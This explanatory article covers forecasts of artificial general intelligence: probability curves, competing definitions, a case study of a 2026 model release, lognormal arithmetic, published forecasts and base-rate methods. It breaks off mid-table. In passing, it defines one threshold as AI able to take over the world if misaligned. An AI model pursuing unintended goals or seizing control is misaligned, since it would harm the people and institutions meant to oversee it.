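# Forecasting artificial general intelligence with a central date in the 2040s and a long late tail

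## What a forecast of artificial general intelligence states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds capable humans across most or all cognitive work. AI researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive by surveying experts, pooling forecasts, extending trends in AI capabilities, or estimating how much computing power it might need. Their answers range from "it is already here" to some time in the next century, and most have moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median forecast in 2020 put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026, its users' pooled forecast was an even chance of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

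Some forecasters give artificial general intelligence (AGI) even odds of arriving by a date in the 2040s, with a small chance that it arrives within a few years and a substantial chance that it arrives after 2100. This forecast is easy to misread, partly because it spans many years and partly because "AGI" can refer to quite different events.

### The curve and its vocabulary

A forecast of this sort gives, for each future year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. The probability starts near zero and rises towards a limit, which is below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive.

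The dates that people quote are points on this curve, called quantiles. The 10% quantile, or 10% year, is the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival. The median, or central date, is the 50% year, so arrival by then is as likely as arrival later or never. The 80% interval runs from the 10% year to the 90% year.

The table below gives an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026, with years counted from that date.

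| Probability of arrival by then | Year | Years from start of 2026 | Average yearly chance since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 2046 | 20 | 3.6% |
| 90% | 2126 | 100 | 2.0% |

The last column gives the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not already arrived. The probability that AGI has not arrived falls from 90% in 2030 to 50% in 2046, which corresponds to a constant yearly hazard rate of 1 − (50/90)^(1/16), or about 3.6%. So a forecaster whose median is twenty years away still thinks AGI has a real chance of arriving in any single year, and that this chance stays roughly similar for decades.

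The example is right-skewed, meaning that its range extends further after the median than before it. The forecast places 40% of the probability in the 16 years between the 10% year (2030) and the median (2046), and spreads another 40% over the 80 years between the median and the 90% year (2126). The last 10%, after 2126, includes the chance that AGI never arrives.

A single year is a poor summary of a curve this lopsided. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI soon. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he sees only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who hears only "2028" or "four years" will think he is more certain than he is.

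A conditional forecast needs more care still, because it holds only if a stated condition comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a much-quoted example. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not an even chance. The experts' conditional 75% year was 2065, which implies a 60% chance by then, so the unconditional median must fall between 2050 and 2065, probably in the later 2050s. These figures are rough, since medians of separate answers need not fit together exactly. Removing the condition makes the experts' median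 later, and adding one to the invented forecast makes its median earlier. If AGI is assumed to arrive before 2126, that median moves from 2046 to about 2043.

### Thresholds in use

A forecast curve means little until the forecaster defines the event being predicted. Two of the most demanding definitions come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) told one set of respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to exclude tasks where being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Under this definition, HLMI has not arrived if people still do even one of the remaining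 tasks better or more cheaply, and manual tasks count.

Other respondents were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, one would expect FAOL to come no later than HLMI, or soon after it, but respondents put it about 70 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or answered about what employers would use machines for rather than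 what machines could do. Because the gap remains unexplained, a date for one threshold cannot be used as a date for the other.

The label HLMI can also mislead because it has been defined in two ways. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier used it for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues set a far higher bar, asking about machines that outperform everyone at everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human review, gives both definitions and at one point attaches the easier one to the AI Impacts results. That could lead a reader to think that researchers expect machines in the 2040s to meet only the lower standard, although Grace and colleagues had asked about the higher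 one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes manual work and raises the standard of comparison. It requires a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise as people get better with AI help. This definition is looser than HLMI because it allows higher costs and failure on some tasks, but it is still much more demanding than "as good as an average office worker". The panel forecast the year in which more than half of its members agree that such a system exists, which is slightly different from the year in which the definition is met.

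Full automation of remote work is a simpler idea. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, each gave a probability curve for the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Remote jobs are a convenient measure because the worker already does everything through a computer. The word "current" fixes the list of jobs, so new kinds of work don't change what is being forecast. The remaining 1% allows for a few unusual jobs that AI systems still couldn't do.

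Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an exceptionally good record, chose an adversarial Turing test, in which judges question a machine and a capable human and try to tell them apart. The test doesn't require a robot or consider cost. A machine that passed would have no weakness that a determined questioner could find by talking to it, but it might still be unable to run a project for six months. Metaculus goes further by requiring four conditions, including general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict in one respect, because robotics lags behind other fields and could delay the date. It also considers the definition too lax, because a system might meet all four conditions and still fail at most remote jobs, since none of the conditions covers long-running independent work or new scientific ideas.

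Ord defines his own threshold by AI's effects on the world. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely describes as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Both conditions are hard to observe, because the first concerns a takeover that people hope will never happen and confirming the second would take years of data.

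### GPT-6 Astra as a hard case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The launch materials do not formally claim this, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria in Marcus's own definition, according to Business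 Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

The claim is strongest under OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and a system could meet the definition despite large gaps in its abilities. Even so, the evidence is mixed. Business Standard lists scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures cannot show whether Astra outperforms people, but the 41.4% score makes it harder to call the system highly autonomous across most work.

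The result that drew the most attention came from ARC Prize, a non-profit that defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With the second setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

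ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes that a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra did not do. ARC Prize's reading seems right, because its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can pick up, and the games sample one sort of learning. They also have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks.

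Astra clearly falls short of HLMI, and nobody has shown that it meets any of the other stricter thresholds. HLMI requires machines to do "every task", but according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), GPT-6 still fails some of the debugging problems that OpenAI uses to test research skill, which experienced people can solve in a few hours or days. FAOL would require machines that can do research, perform surgery and drive trucks, but the launch demonstrations concern work on a computer.

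The debugging failures do not rule out the Forecasting Research Institute's version, which lets a system fail on a tenth of an occupation's tasks. Judging Astra by that version would require comparing it with top-decile professionals in each occupation, and that comparison is missing. The nearest outside evidence comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked Astra below its predecessor on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. That ranking compares models, so it does not measure the distance to human professionals, but the result would be strange for a system that had just overtaken the best people in every office job.

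The AutomationBench score is again the closest thing to evidence on whether AI can replace 99% of remote jobs, and it suggests that AI is still far from doing so. Success at silent puzzle games is weak evidence that a system could pass an adversarial Turing test. Ord's threshold requires the rate of scientific progress to double, and better scores on science tests don't show that it has.

Even under a milder definition of AGI, only a minority of researchers in one poll thought it already existed. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already exists, while 52.4% thought AGI still needs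 a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and does not represent the field, but it shows that some people outside the companies that sell these systems also think AGI already exists.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan sensibly for the climb through it, but as the mist thickens around them they may not agree on when they entered it. Writing before Astra's release, he already thought it debatable whether AI had reached that point, though his own bar was somewhat higher. Someone who forecasts AGI in late 2026 with a median of 2046 must therefore have a demanding threshold in mind, something like HLMI or the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. Under the loosest definitions, that forecast may already be wrong.

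### Capability, deployment and social change

Even with the threshold fixed, dates may refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on employment until 2045 can therefore both be right.

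The length of the gaps is disputed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. The gaps may be shorter for AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, software spreads through data centres that already exist, and a capable enough AI could help firms install it.

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the timing of both stages in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does even half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten, with regulation as the main reason for delay. Adding the two medians gives about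 2044, although medians do not strictly add. Alexander could therefore answer "2034" or "the mid-2040s", depending on whether he was asked about AI's capabilities or its actual use. Much of the apparent disagreement between early and late forecasters may come from this difference in what they are forecasting, although Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains when people use the same definition and look at the same information.

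HLMI, FAOL and the replacement of remote jobs are capability thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI also includes a small element of deployment, since the system must be available to buy at an acceptable price. Ord's definition of transformative AI falls partly in the last stage.

### Forecasts current in 2026

Most people in the industry give earlier dates than the 2040s. In early 2025, company leaders were speaking of two to five years, though 80,000 Hours notes that they both see the next generation of systems first and have every reason to promote them. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is an exception, with a median of 2045 for remote work. In the large surveys, a median in the 2040s looks ordinary. Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, and the results were published in September 2026. The year with a 50% chance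 was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Forecaster | Threshold | Date of statement | Even odds by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Personal judgement, no formal definition | September 2026 | Already reached | Fried |
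| Daniel Kokotajlo | As good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Current in 2026 | 2030 | Forethought |
| Metaculus users | Four conditions, including robotics | February 2026 | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 2026 | 2038 | Forethought |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | HLMI | December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Cited by Ord in 2026 | 2045 | Forethought |
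| Superforecasters | 90th-percentile professional, every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts | 90th-percentile professional, every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | All occupations automatable | December 2024, published September 2026 | 2098 | Portfolio |

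## Why the uncertainty is narrower before the central date than after it

The example forecast's 80% interval extends five times as far after the median as before it. A forecaster with no special insight into the next few years would still end up with a range of this shape, mostly because of arithmetic. The near future may well be easier to predict than the distant future, but that is a claim about how accurate forecasts are, and it isn't needed to explain the lopsided range.

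### Dividing distance by speed

AGI cannot arrive in the past, so if the median is 20 years away, AGI can come at most 20 years before the median but can come a century after it. This limit makes the range lopsided only when the forecaster is very unsure. Engineers who expect a bridge to open in 20 years, give or take two, can have a symmetric range because even their earliest date is far from the present.

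The rest of the asymmetry comes from the way a waiting time depends on speed:

waiting time = remaining distance ÷ speed of progress

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI needs 20 more units of progress to reach AGI and gains one unit a year, so the wait is 20 years. If AI actually gains two units a year, the wait is 10 years, and if it gains only half a unit, the wait is 40. So a twofold error in the forecaster's estimate of speed brings AGI forward by 10 years or delays it by 20. A fivefold error makes the wait 4 or 100 years.

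The asymmetry remains even if the forecaster treats errors in speed as amounts rather than ratios. If the distance is 20 units and the speed is one unit a year, give or take half a unit, the wait could be as short as about 13 years or as long as 40. Errors in distance don't produce this asymmetry when they are treated as amounts. At a known speed of one unit a year, a distance of 10 to 30 units gives a wait of 10 to 30 years, which is symmetric around 20. The asymmetry therefore depends on either real uncertainty about speed or uncertainty about distance that is expressed in ratios, such as half or double the central estimate.

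In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord points out that AI systems keep mastering one benchmark after another, and that there may be one more layer of capability to master, or ten. A forecaster who cannot tell which could misjudge the remaining distance to AGI by a factor of several.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so ln(wait) = ln(distance) − ln(speed). If the errors in the two logarithms are independent, their variances add. Suppose the forecaster's 80% ranges for distance and speed each extend a factor of 3.1 either way. The 80% range for the wait then extends a factor of five either way. This is less than the product of the two factors, which is almost ten, because an error in one estimate sometimes offsets an error in the other.

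The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm tends towards a bell curve. The lognormal is therefore a reasonable first guess for the wait until AGI, though the factors behind AI progress are not really independent. A collapse in investment, for example, would slow several of them at once.

### The example forecast as a lognormal

The example's waits of 4, 20 and 100 years fit a lognormal exactly, because each is five times the one before. The logarithms of the waits then follow a bell curve, whose 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Their standard deviation, usually written σ, is therefore ln(5) ÷ 1.28, or about 1.26.

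Three common ways of summarising this curve give very different dates:

- The mode, or likeliest moment of arrival, is 20 × exp(−σ²), about 4 years away, in 2030.
- The median is 20 years away, in 2046.
- The mean is 20 × exp(σ²/2), about 44 years away, in 2070.

The mode, or most likely single year for arrival, is 2030, even though the forecast gives only about a 10% chance of arrival by then. A small chance of extremely long waits makes the mean so late that about 73% of the probability falls before it.

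People do confuse a forecast's mode, its single most likely year, with its median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that while the team was writing the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept 2027 partly because it was still his mode and partly because changing it would have been a nuisance. Other team members had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

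One commenter on Ord's Forethought essay defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. A step-by-step plan might add up to four months, while a sensible estimate is six because it allows for individually unexpected delays. Like the four-month plan, a detailed story about AGI follows one course of events in which nothing in particular goes wrong, so it tends to reach AGI before the median date.

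The lognormal gives a 39% chance of arrival before 2040, about 17% in the 2040s, and 44% in 2050 or later. Its median therefore falls in the 2040s, even though arrival is more likely in the 2030s, at 29%.

The hazard rate rises to about 4% a year in the early 2030s, then falls to 3.2% by 2046 and 1.4% by 2126. It falls because each year without AGI makes it more likely that the distance to AGI was long or progress toward it slow. Ten years without AGI would move the median into the late 2050s.

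### Forecasts that people have actually made

Samotsvety's forecast of 21 January 2023 is a better test than an invented one, whose numbers can be chosen to look tidy. Epoch AI rated it the best judgement-based forecast in a review of the literature. Eight members of the team each gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI, and their answers averaged 2026, 2041 and 2164 (Samotsvety, 2023).

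The event was a machine passing an adversarial Turing test against a person who was in the top 5% for general knowledge and could consult experts. To pass, the machine had to convince at least half the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the human contestants. Samotsvety told its forecasters to follow the intent of this definition where its literal wording produced silly results.

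Counting from January 2023, the waits are 3, 18 and 141 years. The range is lopsided in years, with 15 before the median and 123 after it, but nearly even in ratios, since the median wait is 6 times the shortest and the longest is 7.8 times the median. The starting date matters because treating these as forecasts made in 2026 would imply a 10% chance of arrival after no wait.

A lognormal with a median of 18 years and a σ of 1.5 also comes close to three other answers from the same forecasters. It implies a 26% chance by 2030, 61% by 2050 and 83% by 2100, while their average answers were 31%, 63% and 81%. Because the forecasters gave separate numbers rather than a formula, the match is some evidence that the lognormal describes how people think about the question, though not evidence that they are right.

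Their answers also imply a hazard rate for each period:

| Period | Chance of no AGI at the start | Chance of no AGI at the end | Average yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026 | 100% | 90% | 3.5% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 90% | 69% | 6.4% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 69% | 37% | 3.1% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 37% | 19% | 1.3% |

As in the example, the yearly chance rises for a few years and then declines. The late 2020s stand out more here, because Samotsvety's forecasters thought AGI was about twice as likely in each of those years as in a typical year of the 2030s or 2040s. Their estimate already allowed for possible disruption. They estimated, very tentatively, that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan.

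Two later forecasts have even longer tails. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, predicted an easier threshold than AGI, the point when AI could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. His 10%, 50% and 90% dates were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. Ord's forecast of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

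| Forecast | Wait to 10%, 50% and 90%, in years | Median ÷ 10% wait | 90% wait ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 4, 20, 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 3, 18, 141 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | 1.5, 6.5, 59 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | 3, 12, 100 | 4 | 8.3 |

A lognormal would have equal numbers in the last two columns. All three real forecasts stretch further than that on the late side.

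Lifland's reasoning suggests why the uncertainty is wider after the central date. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model run with his assumptions gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median later by less than two years and the 90th percentile by 23, mainly because the model might have flaws he hadn't noticed, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model's forecast and thought the adjusted date had held up better than the original.

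When the expected wait is short, an overlooked shortcut can shorten it by only a few years, while an overlooked obstacle can lengthen it by decades. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount.

### Whether the next few years are easier to predict

Samotsvety's individual answers may suggest that forecasters know more about the near future. The years by which they gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving all fell between 2025 and 2028. Their medians ran from 2034 to 2060, and the 90% years ran from 2075 to 2250 among those who gave one.

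Much of this apparent agreement disappears when the answers are compared as ratios of waiting times. The longest wait to the 10% year was 2.5 times the shortest (5 years against 2), compared with 3.4 times for the median and 4.4 times for the 90% year. Disagreement grows with distance, but far less than the calendar years suggest. All eight people thought AGI might be possible soon, so their 10% years could not be many years apart. When asked directly for the chance of AGI by 2030, they gave answers between 20% and 40%.

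Other good forecasters disagreed much more with Samotsvety. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in October 2022, the superforecasters in a forecasting tournament gave about a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Less than three months later, Samotsvety's average for AGI by 2030 was 31%. The events differ, and Bostrom might not call a machine AGI even if it could pass a Turing test. But this seems unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap between forecasts that look about seven years ahead.

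Samotsvety's near-term forecasts were not very stable either. In late 2022 its forecasters gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. By January 2023 they had raised the 20-year figure to about 50% and the 2100 figure to 81%, so the nearer forecast moved more. Samotsvety attributed the change to more time spent thinking, direct experience with the latest AI systems, and a shift from general priors towards year-by-year reasoning about AI progress.

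Samotsvety's track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. According to the essay on the tournament, there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to long-range questions, or to unfamiliar kinds of events. A good record on one-year questions is therefore some reason to trust a forecast of AI in 2027, but only a weak reason to trust a probability for 2035, let alone 2100.

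It is still reasonable to think the near future is easier to predict, because more of today's world will still be there. Ord notes that if transformative AI came in 2028, it would probably come under the same American president, from the same leading companies and with broadly the same technology. By 2035 all of these could have changed. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network they are built on.

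A forecaster can be specific about the conditions for AI progress in 2028 but can only guess at those in 2045, so the hazard rates for later decades are less well founded. That alone does not make the range longer after the median than before it.

### The chance that AGI never arrives

Two of Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave no year by which they were 90% confident AGI would arrive. Both put the chance that it would ever arrive between 80% and 90%, because a catastrophe might permanently prevent it. One of them specified catastrophes other than misaligned AI, and noted that more advanced AI could make some of these more likely, for instance if militaries used it in nuclear command.

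The published average of 2164 leaves these two out. If they are counted as later than any date, the median of the eight answers falls between 2200 and 2250. The near-even ratios above depend partly on this omission, and the headline figures understate the weight of the team's late tail.

A pure lognormal eventually reaches 100%, so it gives no probability to AGI never arriving. If the forecaster instead gives that outcome a 5% chance and keeps the example's three dates, 2126 becomes the year by which AGI has arrived in 94.7% of the worlds where it ever arrives, since 90 is 94.7% of 95. If the chance of AGI never arriving is above 10%, the forecast has no 90% year.

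If there is any chance that AGI never arrives, the average wait is infinite, so the mean of 2070 holds only if arrival is certain. The median stays at 2046 whether the last 10% of the probability falls in the 2130s, in the year 3000 or on AGI never arriving. This is a good reason for forecasters to quote the median.

Two late tails of similar size can also mean different things, so a single figure for "after 2100 or never" doesn't show how forecasts differ. One of the forecasters without a 90% year gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2050 and only 78% by 2100, which implies that AGI will come by mid-century or probably not at all. Another forecaster gave 50% by 2050, 70% by 2100 and 90% by 2200, so the probability keeps rising well after mid-century. The first left 22% for after 2100 or never, and the second left 30%.

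### Two accounts with the same median

The example's dates can come from a mixture of two curves as well as from a single smooth one. Many people who think about AGI are weighing the yes-or-no question of whether current methods, scaled up and refined, will get there. A forecaster who is unsure can write down one curve for each answer and weight each curve by the probability of that answer.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that current methods suffice. In that case the wait is lognormal with a median of 6 years and a σ of 0.6. The other 60% goes to the view that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, with a median wait of 39 years and a σ of 0.7. To find the chance of arrival by a given date, the forecaster multiplies each account's probability by its weight and adds the results:

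- By 2030, the fast account gives 25% and the slow account almost nothing. The total is 0.4 × 25%, or 10%.
- By 2046, the fast account gives 98% and the slow account 17%. The total is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 17%, or just over 49%.

The mixture's 10% year is therefore 2030 and its median is 2046, as in the example. Its 90% year is about 2103, which is earlier than the example's. Adding a 5% chance that AGI never arrives moves the 90% year to about 2126 and the median to 2048.

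| Period of arrival | Single lognormal | Mixture, without "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030s | 29% | 31% |
| 2040s | 17% | 13% |
| 2050s | 11% | 11% |
| 2060s | 7% | 9% |
| 2070s to 2090s | 12% | 15% |
| 2100 or later | 15% | 11% |

The lognormal column adds up to 101% because of rounding. The two columns are so similar that nobody could tell from the dates alone which kind of reasoning produced them. Yet the fast account has its median in 2032 and the slow one in 2065. The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2046, although neither account has AGI typically arriving then.

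The median also depends heavily on the weights. If the forecaster raises the chance that current methods suffice from 40% to 60%, without changing either account, the median moves from 2046 to 2036. If the chance falls to 20%, the median moves to 2057. Two people who agree on how long each route would take can therefore have medians two decades apart because they disagree about whether current methods suffice.

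The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds a view of this kind. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he called AGI timelines "very lognormal" and "either this decade or bust", though by "bust" he meant only a lower probability in each later year. He thinks the computing power behind recent progress cannot keep growing so quickly beyond 2030, and that the yearly chance of AGI drops sharply after that. If AI progress is slower than he expects, he can imagine a relatively normal world into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

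Although Patel uses the word "lognormal", his picture is closer to the mixture. In a lognormal, the yearly chance declines gradually, while he expects it to fall at a particular time for a particular reason. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar role, which is also the median date in the fast account above.

### What a broad forecast is good for

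The median is of very little use as a prediction of when AGI will arrive. It can fall in a decade that neither account favours, and it can move by ten years when one weight changes. Under the lognormal, the probability that AGI arrives in the 2040s is one in six.

A forecaster with a median in 2046 still rejects two common views, that AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2035 and that it will probably not arrive this century. Both views have practical consequences.

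The full curve is more useful than the median because people usually need to know whether AGI will arrive before something else happens. Under the example's lognormal, AGI has a 13% chance of arriving within five years and a 29% chance within ten, so someone starting a ten-year project has about a 71% chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years a book needs to have an effect, so he reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth. Kokotajlo's probability curve puts 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

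In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution, partly because well-informed people have disagreed for years and still do. A forecaster with a narrow range must think that those who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although between equals they should do so about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

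Ord's other reason is that the experts' own ranges are broad. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil's 2023 forecasts for remote work had very different medians but similar shapes, and they overlapped substantially. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier. He thinks simply mixing the three forecasts would be a reasonable approach.

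Some of the breadth may come from vague definitions rather than ignorance of the future. Ord illustrates dramatic change with AI able to take over the world, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. A commenter on another copy of the Forethought essay thought these could happen years apart and that each needed its own curve. Ord accepted a similar criticism elsewhere but replied that precise definitions have drawbacks too. A forecast about 99% of remote jobs can depend on how hard the last 1% are to automate, which is not what he wants to know.

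Another reply to Ord accepted a wide range of dates but not his emphasis. Its author gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Taking other experts' views into account widened the author's distribution somewhat and moved the median later, but also raised the probability of very early dates. The author still thought most people should work on the early scenarios, because that work has more influence and remains useful if AGI comes late.

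Ord's argument is strong against narrow ranges but doesn't help much in choosing a median. His 80% interval, from 2029 to 2126, is almost the same as the example's, although his median is eight years earlier. The breadth he recommends is compatible with a central date in the 2030s or the 2040s, so choosing between them requires evidence about AI.

He also warns against treating a broad range as permission to pick any date inside it. He compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as before because experts also consider it credible that it won't.

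## What base rates alone suggest

A forecaster who knew nothing about how AI works could still estimate when AGI might arrive, using a base rate drawn from the history of AI research and other ambitious projects. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and by the start of 2026 they had spent 70 years without meeting the stricter definitions.

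### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed at the outset that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

For AGI, let each year be a trial. If p were known, the chance of N failures in a row would be (1 − p)^N. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(N + 1). By the same calculation, the chance of N + n failures in a row is 1/(N + n + 1). Dividing this by 1/(N + 1) gives the chance that n more years fail after N have already failed, which is (N + 1)/(N + n + 1). With N = 70, the chance of success within the next n years is therefore:

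n ÷ (71 + n)

This gives 5% by 2030, 22% by 2046 and 50% by 2097. The 90% year is 2665.

The rule looks much worse at the start of the period. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and 91% within ten, though anyone who knows about research would have expected it to take more than a year. The rule is similarly implausible for a building that has stood for one month. It gives roughly even odds that the building will come down within another month, when anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to last far longer. The 91% figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, and rises to 99% if each month counts as a trial. After 70 years the unit hardly matters (monthly trials still give 22% by 2046), but the absurd starting assumption still affects the answer.

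### Choosing a better starting point

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but replaces the even odds. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than a human's cost.

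The most important choice is the first-trial probability, the chance that someone relying only on base rates would have assigned to AGI being developed in the first year of research. Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | What Davidson takes from it | First-trial probability | His view of its relevance |
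|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
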